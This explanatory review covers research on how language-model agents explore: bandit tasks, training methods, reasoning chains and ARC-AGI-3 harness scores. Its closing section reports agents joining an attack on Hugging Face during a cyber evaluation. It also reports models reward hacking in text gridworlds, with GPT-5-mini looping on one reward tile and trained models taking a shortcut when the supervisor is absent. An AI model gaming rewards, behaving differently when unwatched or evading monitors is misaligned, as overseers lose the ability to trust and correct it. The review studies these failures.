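In the MAGE experiments, LaMer did worse than training on single attempts in three of the five tasks, including Sokoban and WebShop, where Jiang and colleagues had found clear gains. Among other differences between the two studies, only the MAGE experiments let the model reason at length before acting. Given these conflicting results, rewarding several attempts can't be relied on to beat ordinary training.

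Yang and colleagues emphasize how steeply MAGE improves over repeated attempts. On WebShop, for example, its success rate rises from 66.4% on the first attempt to 100% by the fifth. Their measure counts a task as solved if any attempt so far has succeeded, so the score can't fall. Five independent attempts with a 66.4% chance each would already solve 99.6% of tasks. Researchers could test how much the model learns between attempts by erasing its memory after each one and comparing the results with those when it keeps its memory.

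### Practising many kinds of task

Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, kept to single attempts but varied the tasks. Their method, PAPRIKA, uses ten groups of tasks in which the model must gather information over several turns. Another language model plays the environment in twenty questions, guess my city, customer service and murder mystery. Ordinary programs run Wordle, Mastermind, Battleship, Minesweeper, a bandit, and a puzzle about the rule that updates a row of cells.

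Most of these tasks have no known algorithm for a model to imitate, so PAPRIKA trains the model on its own best runs. Llama 3.1 8B played most tasks 20 times at a high temperature, with a filter that removed very unlikely words to keep the text coherent. For each task, the researchers paired the run that succeeded in the fewest turns with a random one that had failed or taken much longer, because always using the worst run gave less varied data.

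The model first learned to imitate 17,181 successful runs. It then trained on 5,260 pairs with direct preference optimization, which maximizes

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(h^w)}{\pi_{ref}(h^w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(h^l)}{\pi_{ref}(h^l)}\right)$$

$h^w$ is the better run and $h^l$ is the worse run. $\pi_\theta(h)$ is the probability the model being trained gives to its own words in run $h$, $\pi_{ref}(h)$ is the same probability under the original model, $\beta$ sets the scale, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The model learns to make the better run more likely relative to the worse one. This can lower the probability of both runs, so the researchers added an imitation term for the better run.

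Preferring the shortest success encourages exploration within one attempt. In twenty questions, an uninformative question uses up a turn and makes the run less likely to be the shortest success. The average success rate across the ten groups rose by 47% in relative terms, and the trained model generally needed fewer turns.

Most of the computation in this method goes into generating runs, and some tasks produce little to learn from. If the model always fails a task, for example, there is no successful run to prefer over the others. Tajwar and colleagues therefore measure a task's learning potential by dividing the standard deviation of the results by their average. If half the runs take 5 turns and half take 15, the average is 10, the standard deviation is 5 and the ratio is 0.5. If every run takes all 20 turns, the ratio is 0.

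Their curriculum treats groups of tasks as the arms of a bandit and uses UCB to choose which group to sample next. They tested it on the game twenty questions, with topics sorted into easy, medium and hard. After three rounds of training, the average success rate was only 1.4 percentage points higher than with random sampling.

### Exploring without a task

*Look Before You Leap* measures exploration separately from success. A program reads the internal state of a simulated world and lists checkpoints: places to reach, objects to find, and actions that objects allow, such as opening a drawer. The agent receives no task, only an instruction to explore for up to 100 steps, and may stop earlier. Its checkpoint coverage is

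$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{checkpoints discovered}}{\text{all checkpoints}}$$

The test covers ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments) and TextCraft (a game of combining materials). Claude Opus 4.5 discovered 89.5% of the checkpoints on average and GPT-4.1 discovered 49.3%. Qwen3 4B discovered 28.5%, which fell to 18.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks.

| World | Steps before training | Coverage before | Steps after | Coverage after |
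|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 19.2 | 35.5% | 35.5 | 32.8% |
| ScienceWorld | 87.8 | 29.3% | 43.4 | 12.9% |
| TextCraft | 21.9 | 20.6% | 14.5 | 10.8% |

Most of the fall occurred in ScienceWorld and TextCraft, where the trained model also stopped much sooner. In one published run in an ALFWorld bedroom, a model trained only on tasks wrote "done" as its first action. Such a model may have learned that there is nothing to do without a goal, which is different from being unable to explore. The ALFWorld results are better evidence of worse exploration, because the trained model took nearly twice as many steps on average and still discovered slightly less.

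*Look Before You Leap* remedies this by rewarding coverage directly. Five of every six training runs receive a reward for completing a task, and the sixth receives its coverage score as the reward. In the same bedroom, a model trained this way reached 87% coverage in 49 steps and discovered that it could carry only one object at a time.

This training raised Qwen3 4B's average success from 73.9% to 77.2% when it went straight to the task, and to 79.5% when it first explored and wrote itself a summary. The model trained only on tasks gained nothing from exploring first. The benefit of exploring is modest for a phase that can take up to 100 extra steps, and the paper acknowledges that many real environments are too large to explore in advance. Too much exploration training also hurt task performance. On ALFWorld, a model rewarded only for coverage completed 49.7% of tasks, compared with 90.5%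 for the model trained on the mixture.

### Letting a small network explore

Another approach has a different system explore. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, trained small neural networks, called scouts, on puzzles and games such as Sudoku and a 2×2 Rubik's cube. A scout has about 10,000 parameters and can play far more games than a language model with the same amount of compute. A program turns the best scout's runs into text for the language model to imitate, and reinforcement learning then improves its play.

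Qwen2.5 3B reached an average score of 0.86 this way, compared with 0.38 when it learned by reinforcement learning alone. On a cube scrambled with three turns, the method also used 60% less GPU time. But the better type of scout averaged 0.83 by itself, so the language model added little on these tasks. It added more when it learned from a poorly trained scout, solving 60% of the cubes when the scout solved only 34%.

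This method reduces the need for a language model to explore well, but it requires a simulator that a small network can play. The language model mainly learns what the scout discovered about one game and gets much less practice at discovering things itself.

### How far the training carries over

So far, there is more evidence that training teaches strategies that carry over to similar tasks than that it teaches a general habit of exploring. PAPRIKA offers the most direct test, in which Tajwar and colleagues trained the model on nine of ten task groups and tested it on the tenth. In the bandit task, the model had 20 tries in total across five buttons and then had to name the best one. Its success rate rose from 42.25% to 62.25% without any bandit training.

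Some of this gain may come from learning the answer format rather than from better exploration. A single badly formatted answer ended a bandit run as a failure, and several of the other groups taught the same format. The final score is also not high. Given the payoffs the researchers describe, pressing each button four times and naming the one with the best average would succeed about 76% of the time.

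Training on the other groups barely helped with Mastermind, where the player guesses a hidden code using feedback on earlier guesses. Wordle was among those groups and requires similar reasoning, so a general habit of testing and eliminating possibilities should have carried over. Tajwar and colleagues expect that some groups will not improve, or will even get worse, but think that training on more groups would help.

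The other studies mostly test variations on familiar tasks. Jiang and colleagues trained on four types of ALFWorld task and tested on two others. On one of those two, cooling an object and putting it away, the success rate was 81.0% with LaMer and 58.1% with training on single attempts. But the training tasks included heating and cleaning objects, which need nearly the same steps. The gain on cleaning was almost as large (from 67.9% to 90.2%), so LaMer may simply have made the model better at ALFWorld in general.

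*Look Before You Leap* tests for memorized routines more directly, by moving ALFWorld's objects, adding distractors or changing what an action requires. The model trained to explore lost less performance than the one trained only on tasks, and it did better still when it explored before attempting the task. It had evidently learned to check where things were instead of relying on their usual places. Because it had practised exploring in ALFWorld itself, the result doesn't show that it would do the same in an unfamiliar kind of world.

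## How reasoning models explore

Reasoning models learn to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other general tasks, where the reward seldom depends on trying unfamiliar options. If this training still improves exploration, some of the failures in earlier sections may fade without a targeted fix. The evidence so far is mixed. GPT-5 did better than the average adult on blicket tasks with an "all" rule, but DeepSeek-R1 often used the wrong tools after listing the right ones, and posterior sampling with o1-mini failed on a river task with four positions.

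### Random and directed exploration

Psychologists distinguish random exploration from directed exploration. In random exploration, as in epsilon-greedy, a player's choices are noisy, so it sometimes picks a worse-looking option regardless of how much it knows about that option. In directed exploration, as in UCB, the player favours options it knows little about.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured both kinds in people and language models in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, using a choice model, which is a formula that predicts each choice from earlier results. The formula assumes that the player updates its beliefs as an ideal learner would. For each arm $k$ at round $t$, these beliefs consist of an expected payoff $Q_k(t)$ and an uncertainty $S_k(t)$. The probability of choosing the arm is then

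$$P(a_t = k) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,[\,Q_k(t) + \varphi\, S_k(t) + \rho\, I_k(t)\,]\big)$$

where $I_k(t)$ is 1 if the player chose arm $k$ in the previous round and 0 otherwise. A low $\beta$ means noisy choices, and therefore more random exploration. A positive $\varphi$ works like UCB's bonus for uncertainty, so it indicates directed exploration. A positive $\rho$ means that the player tends to repeat its last choice.

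Suppose arm A has an expected payoff of 60 and an uncertainty of 2, while arm B has an expected payoff of 57 and an uncertainty of 6. Ignoring repetition, the values estimated for people in the study's harder task ($\beta = 0.168$, $\varphi = 0.879$) give B a 52% chance of being chosen over A. Without the bonus for uncertainty, that chance would be 38%. With the values for DeepSeek-R1 ($\beta = 0.135$, $\varphi = -2.46$), it is 15%.

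### Where more thinking helped

The easier task has two arms with fixed average payoffs and lasts ten rounds. The harder task has four arms and lasts 300 rounds, and its average payoffs drift, so a poor arm may later become the best. Zhang and colleagues took human data from earlier studies, with 45 people for the easier task and 31 for the harder one. In each setting, each model played the easier task 300 times and the harder one 15 times, with the full log in its prompt.

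Three ordinary models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) either answered at once or wrote out their reasoning first. Among the reasoning models, o3-mini ran with low or high thinking and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off or on, while DeepSeek-R1 had only one setting. The table gives average regret and its standard error. For the four-armed task, regret is calculated from the actual payoffs in each round instead of the true averages.

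| Model | Two arms, less thinking | Two arms, more thinking | Four arms, less thinking | Four arms, more thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.5 ± 0.9 | 12.7 ± 0.7 | 3,599 ± 352 | 2,473 ± 321 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.0 ± 0.6 | 15.7 ± 0.4 | 3,686 ± 292 | 1,504 ± 169 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9 ± 0.7 | 16.6 ± 0.6 | 3,089 ± 314 | 1,678 ± 217 |
| o3-mini | 11.9 ± 0.5 | 14.1 ± 0.5 | 3,064 ± 433 | 1,804 ± 236 |
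| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.7 ± 0.7 | 15.7 ± 0.4 | 2,551 ± 310 | 1,551 ± 172 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 14.0 ± 0.5 | – | 1,532 ± 247 |

People had lower regret than UCB both with two arms (11.3 ± 0.4 versus 14.7 ± 0.4) and with four (1,509 ± 125 versus 2,308 ± 135).

With four arms, more thinking lowered regret for every model tested at two thinking settings. Chance could explain the differences between people and DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on, and two of the ordinary models thinking out loud. It could also explain the difference for o3-mini at high thinking, though that model's average was somewhat worse.

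With two arms, more thinking clearly raised regret for three of the five models. The task leaves little to gain from exploring because the noise is small enough that one try of each arm is usually sufficient, and further tries of the worse arm are mostly wasted. The arms' mean rewards differ by about 11.3 points on average, so a player who tries each arm once and then always picks the better one has a regret of about 11.3, the same as people had. In a 300-round version, where models have more rounds to use what they learn early, the models with more advanced reasoning came close to UCB's regret.

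These results are better evidence that thinking before each choice helps than that reasoning training does. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 from the same base model, but R1 had much more training in reasoning. With four arms, V3's regret when it thought out loud was only 146 points higher than R1's, well within the error. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is not a reasoning model, had the lowest regret of all when it thought out loud. Reasoning training may still matter because it makes a model think at length without being prompted to, but the experiment had too few runs (15 per setting) to show whether it adds anything else.

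### Did the reasoning models explore in a directed way?

In the simple two-armed task, more thinking raised the estimate of $\varphi$ for all five models. For o3-mini, it rose from 1.20 to 2.56, compared with 1.08 for people. In the changing four-armed task, $\varphi$ was 0.88 for people but negative for every language model, including DeepSeek-R1 (−2.46) and o3-mini at high thinking (−4.19). Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking gives models human-like exploration in the simple task, but that even reasoning models do little directed exploration in the changing one.

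The second conclusion is weaker than it looks, because UCB had a $\varphi$ of −9.98 on the same task even though its rule rewards uncertainty. This is probably because UCB assumes that each arm's average reward is fixed. Its bonus depends mostly on how often it has tried an arm, whereas the uncertainty in the choice model also grows while an arm is not being chosen. A player who thinks that old results still hold will therefore seem to avoid uncertain arms. The language models may have made the same assumption, since their prompt mentioned "uncertain rewards over time" but did not clearly state that the averages would change. Like UCB, the language models chose the best-looking arm most often around round 50 and less often later, while people's rate stayed fairly steady.

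The estimates can also mislead when averages are fixed. In the 300-round version with two arms, a purely greedy rule had a $\varphi$ of 3.25, probably because it started by trying each arm once. A rule that picked at random 90% of the time had a $\varphi$ of 27, even though it ignores uncertainty. o3-mini explored too little and settled too soon on early leaders, according to a second choice model that measures how quickly exploration declines as the number of tries grows. Both findings about o3-mini could be right if it tests uncertain arms at first and then stops too quickly.

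Regret doesn't depend on these models, so it is stronger evidence that thinking improved play. For example, thinking out loud cut GPT-4o mini's regret on four arms by about a third, even though its $\varphi$ became more negative and its choices noisier.

### Returning to ideas already examined

A reasoning model also has to explore within its own text, where the options are ways of approaching a problem. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) studied 400 of DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, 100 from each of four kinds of task. GPT-4o labelled the parts of each chain, and the researchers inspected the labels. In a typical chain, the model defines the problem, works through to a first answer, and then reconsiders that answer several times before finishing.

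In some of these later passages, the model tries a new approach, and in some it drops a new approach before getting a result. In others it goes back over an approach it has already examined, which the researchers call rumination. DeepSeek-R1 was asked how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them sit together. It first treated the three as a block and got 720, the right answer. It then fixed one of the three in the middle, which covers only a third of the arrangements, and got 240. Eleven cycles later it repeated the calculation that gave 240, then tried another version and got 480.

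New approaches were more common early in a reasoning chain, although they also reappeared later. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that rumination hinders further exploration. They also find that each mathematics problem has an optimal range of reasoning lengths, beyond which accuracy falls. Unlike pulling a bandit arm again, rereading an argument provides no new evidence, so it helps only if it catches a mistake.

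The measurements of rumination are less convincing than the examples. The researchers counted repeated five-word sequences and found more of them on harder problems. But harder problems usually lead to longer texts, which repeat more phrases for ordinary reasons, such as restating an equation. Rumination also may not be typical of all reasoning models. In a smaller follow-up, Qwen3 reasoned much like DeepSeek-R1, but gpt-oss reasoned very differently.

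### Games without instructions

The models in these two studies are now old. A more recent test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games released in March 2026 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, which changes only when the player acts. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to work out what the controls do and how to win. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine more rules.

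There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 private ones for a competition. The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* explains how the number of actions determines the score. Let $h_l$ be the human baseline for level $l$, which is roughly the median number of actions among first-time players who completed it, and let $a_l$ be the number the agent took. If the agent completes the first $k$ of $n$ levels, the scores for each level and for the game are

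$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right), \qquad E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

Later levels count for more, and the first term in $E$ keeps fast play on early levels from making up for unfinished levels. Suppose an agent completes four of five levels, matching the baseline on the first three and taking twice as many actions on the fourth. It scores $(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 \times 0.25)/15$, or about 47%. The total score is the average over all games.

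Actions taken to learn the rules count the same as actions taken to carry out a plan. Reasoning doesn't count, so a model can think for any length of time before each move. To limit costs, the foundation stops a run once the agent has taken five times the median human number of actions on a level, because finishing the level would then score only 4%.

A score of 100% is also well above average human performance. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the others.

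### From 0.5% to 62.7%

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private games, 0.50% under the current scoring rule. The Decoder reports that the original rule compared agents with the second-best of ten people and gave no extra credit for beating that person. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two later models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

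Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the program that runs the loop between the model and the game. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter version.

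Entries to the prize competition run under much tighter limits. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists an official score of 16.53 on hidden games, achieved offline on one graphics processor within nine hours, and argues that results on the benchmark depend on perception, not planning. The ARC Prize Foundation had concluded that perception did not limit frontier models, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game when a harness supplied a suitable strategy. Both conclusions could be right, since a small offline system may misread a grid that a frontier model reads correctly.

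### What the gap between harnesses shows

OpenAI looked into its models' low scores in July and found two problems with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work the game out again each time from its past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so at most about 42 frames would fit. A late level can take a person 50 actions, so a model could lose its first observations of a level before finishing it.

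Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in its models scoring well, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games found a larger difference.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
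| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The score depended heavily on the amount of reasoning with the Standard harness, but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Much of the reasoning in the Standard harness may have gone into recovering what the model had already worked out, but this would not explain why Astra scored higher in that harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning. Perhaps a model with private reasoning switched off writes more of its thinking into its visible notes, which the harness keeps.

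The model was the same in both harnesses, so much of what looks like poor exploration under the Standard harness must come from losing what the agent had already found out. An agent that forgets a test has to repeat it, and doubling the number of actions cuts a level's score to a quarter. The summaries that helped GPT-4.1 on partly hidden maps may also have hinted at where to go next. The Provider Adapter only preserves and condenses what the model has seen and thought, so Astra's result is better evidence that the model can decide for itself what to try.

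Other harnesses handle more of the task themselves. One raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for running agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with 30.16% without it. Scores like these measure the model and harness together, and the people in ARC Prize's tests had no such tools. In April, ARC Prize planned to keep all harness results off its official leaderboard, but it now reports results from the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter under separate labels.

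### Why a high score may not carry over

Astra explored these games efficiently, at least with the Provider Adapter. At maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Those counts include exploratory moves, so it can't have wasted many. ARC Prize found that once frontier models understand how a game works, they usually play about as efficiently as people. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game.

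But the games leave out the main difficulty of a bandit, which is that the same action can give different results. ARC Prize describes their rules as deterministic, so a single test can show what a key does in a given situation. Astra's score therefore doesn't show whether it would return to a good bandit arm after a bad first result. The games also have definite goals and were chosen because people could finish them, while a scientist or an engineer may be looking for something that doesn't exist.

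The score also doesn't measure how much an agent reasons. An agent that reasons for thousands of words before each move can use few actions, but this may be too slow or expensive for other work. Astra's runs on the semi-private games cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, depending on the harness and the effort setting.

Finally, nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell how unfamiliar the games were to Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation warned at release that a developer could train a model on large numbers of similar generated games. It believes something similar happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, where Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for the puzzles without being told it. The semi-private games are meant to differ from the public ones, so memorized solutions probably don't explain a score near 100%. Practice on similar games could still teach a model what is usually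 worth trying, but that knowledge might be of little use outside such games. ARC Prize has no evidence that Astra was trained this way, but its results can't distinguish a general improvement in exploration from skill at this type of game.

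## What these failures show about goals and risk

An agent that pursues long-run reward should explore whenever the information is worth more than the reward it gives up to get it. A model that fails to do so may be giving too little weight to later reward, misjudging its options, or unable to work out what to do. The safety implications differ, because a system that pursues its goals weakly poses different risks from one that pursues them strongly but with poor information.

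### When an unknown option is worth trying

Suppose a known option always pays 0.6. An unknown option pays 0.9 every time with probability 0.3, and otherwise 0.2 every time, so a single try reveals which kind it is. The cost of that try, compared with taking the known option, is

$$0.6 - (0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2) = 0.19$$

If the unknown option is good, the agent earns 0.3 more at every later step. If it is bad, the agent goes back to the known option and loses nothing more. The average gain per later step is $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$. Over $T$ steps, trying the unknown option is worth $0.09(T-1) - 0.19$ on average. This equals −0.01 for three steps, 0.08 for four and 8.72 for 100.

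An agent that refuses to try an unknown option with 100 steps left may have a short effective horizon, but it would have to be very short. Even in an endless run, trying is better as long as the agent's discount factor is above about 0.68 per step. The agent may instead underestimate the odds, but it would have to put the chance of a good option below about 1.3%. Otherwise, it either can't work out that trying is better, or works this out and takes the known option anyway. Each cause should produce a different response to a change in the task.

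| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Short effective horizon | State the odds and vary how soon a try pays for itself | The agent tries only when the benefit comes within a step or two |
| Wrong belief | State the odds in the prompt | The agent starts trying |
| Inability | Supply the expected total for each plan | The agent starts trying only now |
| Failure to act on a sound judgement | Ask which plan is better, then watch the choice | The agent names the right plan and doesn't follow it |

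These tests are imperfect, since an agent that receives the expected totals also receives a strong hint.

Psychologists already use a test that varies the horizon. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes this test, the Horizon Task, in which a player makes some instructed choices between two slot machines and then gets either one free choice or six. Both versions control the information available before the first free choice in the same way, but only a player with six free choices can use what the first one reveals. A player who pursues long-run reward should therefore explore more on the first of six free choices than on a single one.

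Training can also shorten a language model's effective horizon. *Learning to Explore* (2026) varied the discount factor used to train agents from 0.5 to 1. Agents trained with higher values gathered more information before committing, sometimes too much. Low values removed most of the reward for exploring, so a model with a short horizon may be good at pursuing what its training rewarded.

A discount factor of 0.95, as in *When Greedy Wins*, would not justify refusing the unknown option here. Discounting matters more when an agent needs several observations to learn anything useful. In simulations of planning agents that are not language models, *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) found that an extra incentive to seek information made no difference on a bandit task at a discount factor of 0.9 but raised success by 22 percentage points at 0.99.

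### Evidence that models don't use their full ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate what a model can do from how much of that ability it uses. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and measure it as

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}{\mathbb{E}[R_c] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}$$

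where $R$ is the agent's total reward, $R_0$ is the reward from random choices, and $R_c$ is what the agent would earn if it fully used the abilities it shows on separate subtasks. If random choices build towers 14 cm tall on average, full use of its abilities would give 17 cm and the agent builds 16 cm, its score is 2/3. An agent with poor abilities can still score 1.

In one task, eight models had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from three to five blocks. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. With blocks of 9 cm and 8.5 cm, comparing one measurement of each gives the wrong order about 34% of the time, and comparing the averages of nine measurements of each gives the wrong order about 11% of the time.

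Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most then built worse towers than they could have. Prompt length didn't explain the drop. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure each several times, and went ahead without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but its results stayed far below what its abilities allowed.

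There is good evidence that under-exploration reflects weak goal pursuit. The models could measure accurately and nearly always understood that they had to measure first. They also ranked similarly across tasks, as one would expect if goal-directedness were a stable trait.

Goals other than the one in the prompt may influence a model. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may also train models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block nine times. Their study measures only how well models pursue the stated goal. It excludes reasoning models, because they often invented the environment's replies, and all the models it tests date from early 2025 or before.

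Other results make it less plausible that these failures come from a stable trait such as weak pursuit of reward. Gemma 2 27B tried many more arms when they were labelled with numbers instead of colours, and such a trait wouldn't explain the difference.

Training can remove at least some premature commitments. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes a model that recognized the need to inspect its options but committed before it had finished inspecting them, so it ran out of budget before a valuable item reached its peak. After reinforcement learning, the model inspected everything first, then planned for the whole period. The evidence is a single published pair of runs, and it doesn't show whether training gave the model a stronger goal or a better procedure.

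### Wrong moves that fit the agent's own map

An agent can pursue a goal consistently and still fail because its picture of the world is wrong. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in gpt-oss-20b. The model had to reach a goal square on grids of up to 15 by 15, and its prompt showed the whole grid.

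The model made more wrong moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door, it got the key and reached the goal in every run. When the door was gone and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that an association between keys and progress in games, learned in training, may compete with the goal in the prompt.

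They then trained a small classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity before it reasoned. The reconstructed maps placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions on average, but captured the walls poorly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of failures comes from inaccurate representations of the world rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

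The conclusion is plausible, but the 57.9% figure supports it only weakly. The share was only 37.4% in mazes, where a third of the moves were wrong. Two of the four possible moves can be right on a given map, so some wrong moves would fit it by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one (about 87% versus 82.5%), so the map is at best a rough estimate of what the model used. Editing the activity at a single layer did not change the model's moves.

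Arghal and colleagues had planned to run the same tests on grids with hidden cells. In the first trials, gpt-oss-20b backtracked needlessly, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Raising its reasoning effort didn't help, and neither did adding its earlier reasoning to the log. GPT-5.1-Thinking made the same mistakes except for walking into walls. Both models reasoned about the next step from their current position and largely ignored their past moves. The researchers could not tell whether the models lacked ability or goal-directedness, so they switched to grids that required no memory or exploration.

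Their study therefore offers no direct evidence about the goals of agents that explore too little. The trials with hidden cells were informal, and GPT-6 Astra's later score on ARC-AGI-3 makes it doubtful that the newest models have the same problem.

Many failures in earlier sections have a likelier explanation than weak goal pursuit. GPT-4.1 did much better on partly hidden maps once a program listed the cells it had visited, which suggests that its problem was poor record-keeping. Weak pursuit is a better explanation for the block-measuring task, where the models had the ability and knew what the task required but stopped early. Even that result concerns only the goal in the prompt, and a model could still pursue some other goal strongly.

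### Whether poor explorers are safer

Some harmful strategies take a long search to find. A model that settles for the first adequate approach may never discover how to get around a monitor, for example. Poor exploration could therefore give some protection, but only as long as models continue to explore poorly.

Poor exploration offers less protection when many copies of a model run at once, because one run can find what another misses. Some agents also evidently do search widely. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026).

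Other harmful strategies are easy to find, and a model that stops exploring early may settle on one. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested this with text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments from 2017. In some of these environments, the reward the agent sees differs from a hidden score that measures what the designer wanted. Reward hacking means earning a high visible reward without doing what the designer intended.

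In Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a circuit and earns reward for passing arrow tiles in the right direction. It can also keep earning reward by stepping on and off one arrow tile forever. In one run, GPT-5-mini started doing this after 36 steps, noted in its reasoning that it had been oscillating, and continued. The table gives average results, including those of smaller models after reinforcement learning on the visible reward.

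| Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3 235B, standard | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3 235B, standard, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, after training | about 22 | about 0 |

The untrained models' results are hard to interpret because the prompt described the grid and the possible actions but not the goal. A model that doesn't know it should complete laps isn't clearly exploiting a loophole. Stating the goal closed more than half the gap in hidden score between the standard and reasoning versions of Qwen3.

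The training results are clearer. The Qwen2.5 models began near the bottom on both measures, and training raised the visible reward far more than the hidden score. In the Absent Supervisor environment, which punishes taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, the models learned to take the shortcut. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure of exploration. The models were competent enough to find the nearest reward immediately, and training reinforced that behaviour before they discovered the safe route.

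None of the remedies tried on the Absent Supervisor task worked. One prompt told the model to consider unexplored regions and to question whether the obvious move was best. The model explored more at first, but settled on the same exploit once it came across the shortcut. Showing the model ten past steps instead of two didn't help, nor did giving credit to individual steps. A small bonus for more varied output had no effect, and a bonus ten times as large made the model's text incoherent.

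More exploration may not solve this problem, because the fault in both environments lies mainly in the reward. When the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns more visible reward than the safe route, so a model that tried both would still learn to take the shortcut. In Boat Race, the reasoning version of Qwen3 completed laps and earned a visible reward of 24, hardly more than the 22 from stepping on and off one tile. Training on that reward would do little to make a model prefer laps, even after it had discovered them.

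Island Navigation is a better example of harm from poor exploration, because its visible reward matches the safety score. The smaller models mistook water for the goal and walked into it. Since the agent loses a point with every step, these short episodes scored better than long, aimless ones, and training reinforced the mistake. In one of three training runs, the 14B model learned to reach the real goal and scored close to the maximum. Better exploration can therefore make a model safer when safe behaviour earns more reward and the model hasn't found it yet, but it may only help the model find harmful behaviour when that earns more.

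An agent can also get a good safety score by misunderstanding its environment. In an environment that tests whether an agent avoids being shut down, the reasoning version of Qwen3 got a very high hidden score because it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect.

### Untested assumptions and unreliable statements

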